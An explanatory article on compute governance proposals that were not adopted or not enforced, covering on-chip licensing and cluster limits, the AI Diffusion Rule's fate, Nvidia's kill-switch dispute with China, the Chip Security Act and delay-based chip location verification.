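# Compute governance proposals that were not adopted: on-chip controls, chip registries, cloud identity checks and training-run verification

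## Compute governance and the proposals that were not adopted

Compute governance is the practice of steering artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it depends on. "Compute" means processing power or the chips that supply it. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, so a government that can count, track or withhold those chips gains some influence over who builds such models. From about 2023, researchers and some US officials developed a range of policies based on this idea. Governments adopted a few of them. The rest were not adopted, though some advanced partway.

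### Chips, clusters and how to measure them

The chips at issue are high-end data-centre processors, such as the H100 from the US company Nvidia, not the ones in phones and game consoles. A cluster is a group of chips that can work as a single system. The chips may be in different places, but operators usually keep them in one data centre because sending data over long distances slows the work down. A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds.

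The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it. An arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The best-known threshold in US policy was 10^26 operations.

FLOP measures the amount of computation done. US export controls measure a chip's speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length adjusts for the fact that chips process short numbers faster than long ones. Aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that 12 million TPP is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, or roughly 16,000 TPP per chip. With 16-bit numbers, that is about 1,000 trillion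 operations per second.

At its theoretical peak speed, a single H100 would need about 3,200 years for a run of 10^26 operations. Twenty thousand of them would need about 58 days, and longer in practice, since no cluster reaches that peak.

### Why chips looked like a good place to intervene

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, makes the fullest case for compute governance. It begins with how much compute matters. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold over thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more and buying more chips. They did so because larger runs reliably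 produced more capable models.

Algorithms, data and skilled people are harder to control than chips. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Data is similarly easy to copy, and civil liberties limit how far a government can control skilled people. A chip is a physical object that does one user's work at a time. Sastry and colleagues identified four related properties of chips.

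Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling, and sits in a building the size of several football fields that needs permits and a power connection. Chips are also excludable, because a person must possess one or rent time on it from someone who does, and the holder can cut off a renter. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their specifications. Few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip most AI developers use.

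Supporters of compute governance argue that a government with control over chips could see who is developing advanced AI, influence how computing power is distributed, and enforce rules against reckless projects. It could also act before a model is trained. Once a model exists, running a copy takes relatively few chips and its parameters can be stolen, so a regulator who waits for harmful uses to appear may be too late.

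The case for compute governance has weaknesses, many of which Sastry and colleagues listed. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its customers are computing, and most data centres do a lot of work unrelated to AI. Training spread across many sites would be harder to spot. Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, because a small model for a narrow purpose, such as biology, may be hazardous, and better algorithms let later developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Monitoring could expose private or commercially valuable information, controls could concentrate power in those who run them, and countries cut off from chips have a reason to make their own. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which policies, if any, were desirable. They also warned that some of the ideas were already in pilot projects while others still needed fundamental research.

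Excludability also has a limit, because whoever has the chip controls who can use it. Before a sale, a government can order the manufacturer not to ship, but afterward control passes to the buyer, who may be abroad and may not want to cooperate.

### What governments took up and what they left

Two kinds of compute policy became law: export controls, which require a licence to send advanced chips to certain destinations, and compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to training runs above a set number of operations. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export controls for AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for certain chips bound for China, replacing a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review.

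The proposals that did not become law in the form their authors intended are these:

- On-chip controls, also known as hardware-enabled mechanisms, are functions in a chip's hardware or firmware that report or limit what the chip does.
- Location verification is any check that a chip is where its export licence says it should be.
- A chip registry would record who holds which advanced chips, and where, and would stay up to date as owners resell or move them.
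- A know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud providers, which the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would make companies that rent out computing power establish who their foreign customers are.
- Training-run verification would let outsiders check a developer's claims about what it trained, on which chips and with how much compute, without having to trust the developer.
- International monitoring agreements would commit states to accept checks of this kind on training within their borders.

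An ordinary export control applies when a chip is shipped, while the seller can still refuse to hand it over. These proposals all concern what happens after someone else has the chip, which makes them useful supplements to export controls but also harder to carry out.

### An order revoked and a rule never enforced

Two US policies shaped much of compute governance. President Joe Biden signed the first, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached the higher threshold, though one seemed to have passed the lower.

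An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a successor can cancel it without Congress's approval. President Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, ending the threshold after less than fifteen months. Compute thresholds remained in other laws, including the European Union's AI Act.

The second policy is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and would have put the parameters of the most advanced AI models under export control for the first time. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. Companies had until 15 May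 2025 to comply with most of it.

On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the AI Diffusion Rule, which it described as "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something simpler, in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The promise took eighteen months to keep. BIS sent a final rule rescinding parts of the framework to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as though it were not (*U.S. Department of Commerce,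 Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). GAO also concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the law required Commerce to submit to Congress.

The uncertainty also affected older controls. Companies were unsure whether a 2023 licence requirement covering foreign subsidiaries of firms based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo still applied after the retreat. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

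BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, through an interim final rule that it presented mainly as a measure against companies that get round export controls by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). BIS noted that the Diffusion Rule had never been enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the removed provisions, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model parameters. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on certain foreign-made products stayed, though press reports tend to describe the change simply as a rescission.

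### Degrees of adoption

The Diffusion Rule fits badly under either "adopted" or "not adopted". For a year and a half it stood in the Code of Federal Regulations and nobody had to obey it. Five degrees give a better description of where a proposal stands:

- Argued in papers: researchers have described the policy, but no official has written it down as law.
- Drafted as a rule or bill: an agency or a legislator has produced a text that would bind people if it were completed. A bill that has passed one chamber of Congress still belongs here.
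- Issued but not enforced: the text is legally in effect and the responsible agency declines to apply it.
- Done voluntarily by a company: a firm carries out the measure without any duty to do so, and can stop when it likes.
- Binding: a law, regulation or licence condition is in force and an authority applies it.

These stages form only a rough progression. A tracking system that a chip maker runs voluntarily may change more than a binding regulation that nobody enforces. Proposals can also lose legal force, as Executive Order 14110 did on the day it was revoked.

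Governments sometimes adopt part of a proposal and leave the rest. The November 2026 rule requires exporters to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, which makes part of customer identification binding even though Commerce has not completed its 2024 proposal. "Unadopted" therefore means that a proposal is not binding in its original form, and the term should always be given with a date.

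### Four possible causes

Why a proposal stalled is a separate question from how far it got. Four explanations are common, and they are easily confused with one another.

Industry resistance means that the companies a proposal would regulate opposed it and that their opposition changed the outcome. People often forget to show that effect. Sastry and colleagues noted that chip makers were among the sharpest critics of the export controls on China, but the controls took effect anyway.

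A proposal fails because of immature technology if its mechanism does not yet work against someone trying to defeat it. To isolate this cause, one can ask whether willing companies could comply if a government ordered the measure tomorrow.

A policy can also be flawed in design, meaning that it works as specified but still misses its aim, or its burdens outweigh its benefits. For example, a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations will miss a small model trained on biological data, however accurately developers count. This is presumably why the 2023 order set a second, much lower threshold for such models.

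Missing political demand means that nobody with the power to adopt the measure wanted it enough to act, or that those who wanted it lost office before they could adopt it. From the outside it looks much like industry resistance, since officials do nothing in either case. Telling the two apart depends on what officials would have done if the companies had not opposed the measure, which is often hard to know.

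The Diffusion Rule shows how hard it is to identify why a proposal failed. Technology had little to do with its fate, because the rule relied mainly on licensing, which agencies already know how to do. There is some support for each of the other three causes. Morrison Foerster reports that the retreat of May 2025 came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, which establishes the timing but not the cause. Commerce's stated reasons were largely about the rule's design. The officials who dropped the rule were also not the ones who had written it. However, a general dislike of chip controls cannot fully explain the decision, because the same administration later issued the November 2026 rule, which has a low threshold. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than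 twice that amount without a licence.

One cause can also lead to another. A chip maker has little commercial reason to perfect a tracking or reporting function that no customer wants and no law requires. If the technology is still immature when a legislator asks for it, the lack of earlier demand may be the reason.

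## Controls built into the chip

On-chip controls would build some of the terms of a chip's export licence into its hardware or its firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and runs its basic operations. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers made the case for the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" broadly. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues include functions in network cards and switches, and functions that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a software update.

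Some on-chip controls only report information. They might record how many operations the chip has performed, which firmware it is running or roughly where it is, and somebody then has to decide how to respond. Other controls automatically restrict the chip by slowing it down, stopping it from exchanging data with other chips, or shutting it off. CNAS calls the two kinds "verification" and "operating licenses". The difference matters politically because a buyer might accept a chip that reports on itself but refuse one that a foreign government can stop.

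### The parts that already exist

Many processors already have secure boot, in which the chip checks a digital signature on its firmware at start-up and runs only code that the manufacturer has signed. The signature is a number that the manufacturer computes from the firmware with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can forge it without the secret key. In attestation, the chip uses its own secret key to sign a statement about its identity or software, so a remote party can trust the statement without trusting the chip's owner. Some chips also have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that runs programs the machine's owner cannot read or alter.

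These features block unauthorised apps on iPhones and let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many multiplayer games use a similar device to prevent cheating. CNAS found many of the necessary features in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia.

The blog struct (2024) likened the proposals to digital rights management, the technology that stops people copying films. The comparison is good because in both cases a device enforces somebody else's rules on its owner. It also suggests that on-chip controls could be broken, since people have broken many copy-protection schemes, often because they had the device at home and plenty of time.

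### Metering

The simplest on-chip control is a meter. When the 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the government had no independent way to check their figures. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip generates a pair of keys and shares the public key before any measuring begins. Counters then record clock cycles or another sign of activity, preferably inside a trusted execution environment, and the chip signs the readings with its secret key. The recipient can confirm that the readings came from that chip and that nobody altered them in transit.

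A chip's operation count does not by itself show what the chip was used for. In a training run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 chips, each chip performs 5 × 10^21, and a chip that spent two months on weather simulation could show the same total. A regulator therefore needs to know which chips worked together and what sort of work they were doing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest looking at the number of chips involved, whether they run steadily near full speed, and how data moves between them. An owner could mislead the regulator by adding pointless work to blur the pattern, or by spreading a run over several data centres. Reconstructing a whole training run from such records is a separate, larger problem.

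A single Nvidia H100 already supports confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data and code sealed off during use, but training needs thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues treat it as an open research question how secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs could work across that many chips, and how much they would slow training.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing uses a meter to decide when a chip should stop. The word "offline" means that the chip checks its licence itself and needs no connection to a server while it works. A basic version has four steps:

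1. A regulator, or the manufacturer on its behalf, writes a licence for a set amount of computation and signs it with a secret key.
2. The owner loads the licence. The chip checks the signature and confirms that nobody has already used the licence.
3. A counter runs down as the chip works.
4. At zero, the chip stops until the owner loads a new licence.

Suppose each licence covers 2.6 × 10^21 operations, about thirty days of work for an H100 at its theoretical peak. A developer training a model with 10^26 operations on 20,000 of these chips would use up the initial licences about halfway through and have to ask for more, which the regulator could refuse. The regulator could also refuse to renew the licences of chips in the wrong country, if it knew they were there.

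Existing chips could run such a licensing system on firmware alone if they have three fairly common features. Firmware verification stops the owner from loading firmware that skips the licence check. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling a version from before the check existed. Secure memory that survives a power cut keeps a record of which licences the chip has used. Based on public documentation, the H100 appears to have all three, and by one estimate chips with these features could support licensing within a year. CNAS proposed firmware licences of this kind as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of diversion.

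A firmware licence is vulnerable to physical attack. Such attacks might require expensive equipment and could be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but security still depends mostly on one well-protected component. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks throughout a chip, each of which would check separately for an up-to-date authorisation, so an attacker who defeated one block would still face the others. The blocks have to be built in when the chip is made, so the design would not cover chips already sold.

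### Limits on how many chips can work together

Another way to prevent large training runs is to let each chip run at full speed but stop it from joining a large cluster. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, introduced the "fixed set" in 2024. The manufacturer assembles chips into a group, often called a pod, and authorises each chip to exchange data at high speed only with others in its pod. Communication with anything outside the pod is very slow.

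Training needs fast links between chips because thousands of them must repeatedly combine their results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a variant that puts the control in the networking equipment, where a physical switch selects either a normal link of 400 gigabits per second or a restricted one of 1 megabit per second. One terabyte of data would take 20 seconds over the normal link and about 93 days over the restricted one. The restricted link could still carry text to and from a finished model, so a pod (a group of connected chips) could serve users but would be nearly useless in a large training run. The same paper suggests that pods of around a hundred chips may be small enough to restrict training.

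O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips a chip can connect to. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of the chips it connects to, and only a trusted authority can change the cap. This is more convenient than a fixed set, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and need replacing. But attackers could target the mechanism for raising the cap remotely.

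Enforcing either limit would probably require encrypted connections, with the authority controlling who receives the keys. The H100 has hardware to encrypt traffic between the chip and its host computer. O'Gara and colleagues thought NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's chips, would likely need similar hardware. They thought Nvidia had a commercial reason to add it anyway, because customers who want confidential computing across many chips need the same encryption.

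Limits on linking chips may be easier to evade than licences. An owner has to defeat a licence on every chip, but may be able to get around a fixed set by compromising a few devices and using them as a bridge between pods. Better methods of distributed training would also reduce the need for fast connections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) judges that fixed sets may offer modest near-term benefits but that their long-term value is increasingly doubtful. O'Gara and colleagues also expect decentralised training to weaken limits on clusters more than it weakens licensing. The value of a fixed set therefore depends on how developers train models several years after the chip leaves the factory.

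### Guarantees that several parties can inspect

A fixed set enforces one rule for the life of the chip. A group led by James Petrie and Onni Aarne proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would let hardware enforce rules written later. They presented the proposal in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of a three-part study for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder.

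The design adds a second processor, the guarantee processor, alongside the AI chip. It receives measurements of what the chip is doing, tests them against a set of rules and can produce verifiable claims about the chip's past or future behaviour. It could also block work that breaks a rule. A rule might cap the size of a computation, restrict its type or require a licence. The rules are ordinary software, so the parties in charge could replace them without changing the hardware. Both processors sit in a secure enclosure, which is meant to prevent anyone from bypassing the checks without permanently ruining the device.

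*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares controls integrated into the chip with controls retrofitted to existing hardware. Retrofitting matters because without it, the controls could begin only with a new generation of chips.

The group is mainly interested in agreements between states. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie see the technology's most distinctive advantages in international governance. An ordinary off-switch gives one government, or one company under its jurisdiction, control over everybody else's chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), the group's interim report, instead called for multilateral control and open-source designs that outsiders could audit. Changing a rule could then require cryptographic approval from several governments.

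Opening the chip's design and code to inspection would meet part of the objection that the controls serve only the United States, but it would not show whether the manufactured chip matches the inspected design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks from design through fabrication, finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends several layers of defence. A state suspicious enough to demand an audit of the code would presumably want the factory audited too.

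### The owner with the chip in hand

Security features in commercial products mostly protect an owner against outsiders. An on-chip control must also guard against the owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory and work on it for as long as necessary. CNAS acknowledged that commercial versions of these technologies do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. O'Gara and colleagues want protection that holds against skilled attackers, potentially including states.

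The protection a chip needs depends on who has it. CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A large cloud company with a reputation to lose might comply even if the control were fairly weak. A covert cheat wants to avoid discovery, so if inspectors can visit, it may be enough for the chip to be tamper-evident, meaning that any attempt to open it leaves a permanent trace. An openly adversarial owner does not care about traces. If smugglers have moved chips to a building that inspectors will never enter, only tamper-proofing helps, and it is the hardest standard to meet.

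It is a little surprising that CNAS chose export-control enforcement as an especially promising near-term use, since smuggling is close to the hardest case for on-chip controls. The best defence of the choice is that a laboratory able to open one chip may not be able to afford to open ten thousand. This argument applies only to physical attacks. An attacker could exploit a software flaw on every chip of the same model at almost no cost, which is why CNAS wanted the chip to refuse to run until its owner had installed the latest security updates.

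CNAS thought that the missing functions needed only moderate development effort and that hardening them was the main technical challenge. It estimated that leading firms could do this in 18 months to four years. Had they started when the report appeared in January 2024, the hardware would have been ready between mid-2025 and early 2028. It would then have taken perhaps four more years for enough of the world's chips to have it. There is no comparably firm estimate of the financial cost. O'Gara and colleagues list cost, effects on operations and lead time among the open considerations for all the mechanisms they cover.

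### Research and prototypes by 2026

Chip companies would have to do most of this work, and CNAS suggested rewarding them with market access. The Commerce Department would promise that chips with specified security features would be exempt from future export restrictions or face looser ones. A later primer, CNAS (2024), repeated the idea and named possible public funders, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

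rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* put numbers on the bargain. Its starting point was an exemption that let companies ship up to 1,700 chips without a full licence. For less trusted countries BIS would cut the allowance, then restore it for chips that earned a "High Security" certificate. The country tiers in this proposal came from the AI Diffusion Rule, so it lost its legal basis when Commerce gave up on that rule.

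O'Gara and colleagues identified a commercial motive for on-chip controls that does not depend on export law. Nvidia sells cheaper chips for gaming and more expensive ones for data centres, and some customers have broken its terms by linking large numbers of gaming chips to train AI. A control on linking would let the company enforce those terms, which may be an argument for the technology but is unlikely to persuade customers.

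By spring 2026, public work on these controls had produced mostly papers and designs. ARIA had paid for the three-part flexHEG study, an August 2024 workshop had gathered specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, and researchers had published designs for off-switches and surveys of manufacturing security. Nvidia, however, had privately demonstrated software that uses its chips' confidential-computing functions to estimate where they are, TRT World reported in December 2025. Customers would choose whether to install the software, which reports location but doesn't restrict how the chips are used.

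On-chip controls that report information were close to being a product. Nvidia, whose chips mattered most, had no product that restricted a chip's use, and it had already said publicly that it did not want to build one.

### The kill-switch dispute

At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator met Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that US AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips, according to a news report that the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduced (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The quoted statement relies on these unnamed experts and does not describe a test of an H20. By then, American researchers had spent more than eighteen months publishing plans for such functions,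 and legislators had begun to write them into bills. The regulator may have been treating these proposals as descriptions of existing products.

Nvidia answered with a blog post in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that Nvidia's chips contained any of these and argued that they never should. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote the post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post also urged American policymakers to drop the idea of built-in controls.

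Nvidia argues that any mechanism able to disable a chip is a security vulnerability, whoever has permission to use it. A criminal or hostile government that obtained the signing key, or found a flaw in the mechanism, could disable machines that hospitals and air-traffic systems depend on. Nvidia also argues that good security relies on several layers of protection, and that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, a US government encryption device with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the device, and the official access undermined users' confidence.

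The Clipper comparison is useful but imperfect, because that chip was meant to let the government read private communications, whereas a compute licence need not give anyone access to the owner's data. Nvidia's list of CT scanners, casino machines and game consoles also overstates the reach of most proposals, which concern data-centre chips, although CNAS did consider limited mechanisms on consumer chips if those came under export control. Even so, a licence system needs one or more secret keys, which would be extremely valuable, and chips all over the world would depend on somebody keeping them safe. Splitting control among several parties reduces the risk of theft but makes it more likely that a disagreement leaves legitimate users without a licence.

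Nvidia's other argument concerns trust in American technology. The company has an obvious interest in making it, since China accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of its revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, but that does not make the argument wrong. China's regulator questioned Nvidia even though no law required any such control and the company denied having built one. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China. TRT World reported that analysts doubted the authorities there would let companies buy it, and connected their doubts to the heightened scrutiny. Beijing has other reasons to discourage purchases, including wanting a domestic chip industry, so it is hard to say how much the backdoor suspicion contributed.

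Supporters of on-chip controls reply that Nvidia is attacking something they have not proposed. CNAS had already rejected secret monitoring and insecure backdoors in 2024. In its version, the buyer knows about the control, and the chip's user makes claims that others can check without seeing the underlying data. *The Chip Security Act*, by the AI-risk advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, argues that a location check only reports where a chip is and cannot shut it down. In its post, Nvidia accepts part of this distinction by approving of diagnostic and monitoring software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent.

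I think it is fair to say that reporting and disabling are distinct functions, but a foreign buyer may not find that reassuring.

Secure boot already lets the manufacturer decide which firmware a chip will run, so a later update could add a restriction to a chip that was sold with only a reporting function. CNAS presented this as an advantage because export rules could be changed through a software update, and noted that governments could mandate the features without using them immediately. That flexibility for US officials gives Chinese or Emirati buyers reason to worry that the terms may change after the sale. An open design under shared control would address that worry most directly, but it is the furthest from being ready.

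### Foster's proposal that unlicensed chips should not boot

Proposals for controls that disable chips came closest to legislation in the spring of 2025, when Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill on chip controls. It would have directed regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing them from starting up without a proper export licence (Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025)). Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Preventing unlicensed chips from starting up would be technically harder, but he thought it was time to start detailed discussions with manufacturers.

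The boot rule was not in the bill that followed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025. The bill would have required location verification within 180 days, but only a study of disabling chips. The Commerce Department was to assess possible additions, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and could later require those it judged appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* read that phrase as covering reduced performance or a kill switch, which was reasonable given the text at the time.

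Huizenga's June 2026 version, offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill, removed the phrase. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so it would not require the hardened security module central to CNAS's design.

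Under this wording, the law does not order Commerce to require kill switches. That is weaker than an explicit prohibition, which is how CAIS Action Fund describes similar wording. A separate clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law, so a future administration could still try to use them to obtain a disabling function, for example as a condition of an export licence.

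## How a chip's location can be checked

A location check can run as software on chips that have already left the factory, so it would fit the June 2026 amendment. The leading method uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to work out how far away the chip could be. Brass and Aarne described it in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

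Chips could instead be located by satellite. GPS is accurate to a few metres in good conditions, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and civilian GPS is unencrypted and easy to fake. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin once used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering a problem. O'Gara and colleagues point to newer satellite services that may be harder to fake, though data-centre owners would probably have to install antennas to use them.

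### Timing a reply

Delay-based verification starts with a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip.
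4. The landmark halves the time between sending and receiving, then multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms), so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most about 100 km between the sender and the chip. If a reply takes 10 ms, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the sender.

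Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is meant to be in a data centre nearby. A 10 ms reply rules out China, because even the island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least about 25 ms to reply over fibre, even if the cable ran in a straight line and the chip signed instantly.

Cables do not run in straight lines. One route that IAPS traced from Moscow to New York covered 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. These detours, the routers and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay, which makes the chip look further away than it is.

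An owner can also delay a chip's reply, but the reply cannot travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near, but a slow one could come from any distance. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a 2026 paper on identifying rented chips, calls round-trip time ["one-sided evidence"](#) for this reason.

For export control, only a quick reply matters, because it can show that a chip is outside a restricted country. IAPS distinguishes this from the harder problem of finding a chip anywhere in the world. One landmark is sufficient to rule out the restricted country if it is close enough to the chip.

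IAPS illustrated this with real network timings. In its first case, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A one-way time of 4.665 ms means the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. Part of North Korea is within that range, but IAPS thought a chip there was very unlikely to respond so fast because the country's connections are poor. In the second case, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the maximum distance to 4,848 km, although Shanghai is only about 1,400 km from Osaka. That range includes Japan and most of China, so the regulator can conclude only that the chip might be in China.

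### Which speed to assume

Radio and laser links can carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious regulator could use that figure, since no owner can send signals faster. However, the circle around Osaka in the Tokyo case would then grow to about 1,400 km and reach north-eastern China, so a chip that had never left Tokyo would fail the check. IAPS expected such failures to be common, perhaps in more than half of cases, based on some experiments with real timings.

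The other option is to adjust for how slow the internet usually is. An unsigned implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that landmarks start by timing messages to one another over known distances. For any given delay, they would then assume the distance that about 95% of those measurements fall within. Each landmark would time a chip's reply about twenty times and keep the shortest result, because congestion can only lengthen the delay.

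Calibration makes the circles smaller, and fewer chips fail the check when their reported location is true, but the result no longer rests entirely on physical limits. An owner with a connection much faster than the ordinary internet could make a chip look closer than it is. IAPS noted that most earlier research had assumed nobody would do this.

Calibration helps less over long or awkward routes. IAPS cites an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes longer than 200 ms doesn't rule out any location.

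### The key, the servers and the connection

The method depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If someone copied it, another machine near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute said that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the chip's silicon, where it is hard to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident that the key would be safe from an attacker with physical access. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in re-identifying chips, though only in small tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* takes a similar approach for rented chips that give customers no way to check a key.

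Most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the host computer passes the messages along. The implementation plan allows that processor to relay signatures but not to create them. The signature also has to be part of the reply that the landmark times. If the landmark timed one message and collected the signature in another, the timing might show only where the host was.

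The method also needs enough landmarks in the right places. IAPS thought a few would be enough for a continent such as South America, which is far from any restricted country, but parts of East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a chip in Gdansk would have to reply to a landmark there within about 1 ms to show that it was not in Kaliningrad.

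Estimates of how many landmark servers are needed, and what they would cost, have risen. In 2024 IAPS expected to need several dozen at most, and to spend less than $1 million setting up the system and running it for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published in September 2025, gave a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses the same range and adds up to $1 million for firmware. Even the higher figure is small for a company of Nvidia's size.

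The landmarks have to be trustworthy. A landmark inside a restricted country would locate chips there more precisely, but the government could seize or tamper with it. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a protocol that still works when a large fraction of the participants cheat.

Finally, the chip must be switched on and connected, with a firewall that lets the messages through. A chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse cannot respond. This is a serious gap, because Transformer reports that investigations have typically found smuggling in transit, often through a shell company in a third country. A chip diverted before installation may never respond to a landmark, and the missing response is informative only if somebody has a list of the chips that should have reported by then.

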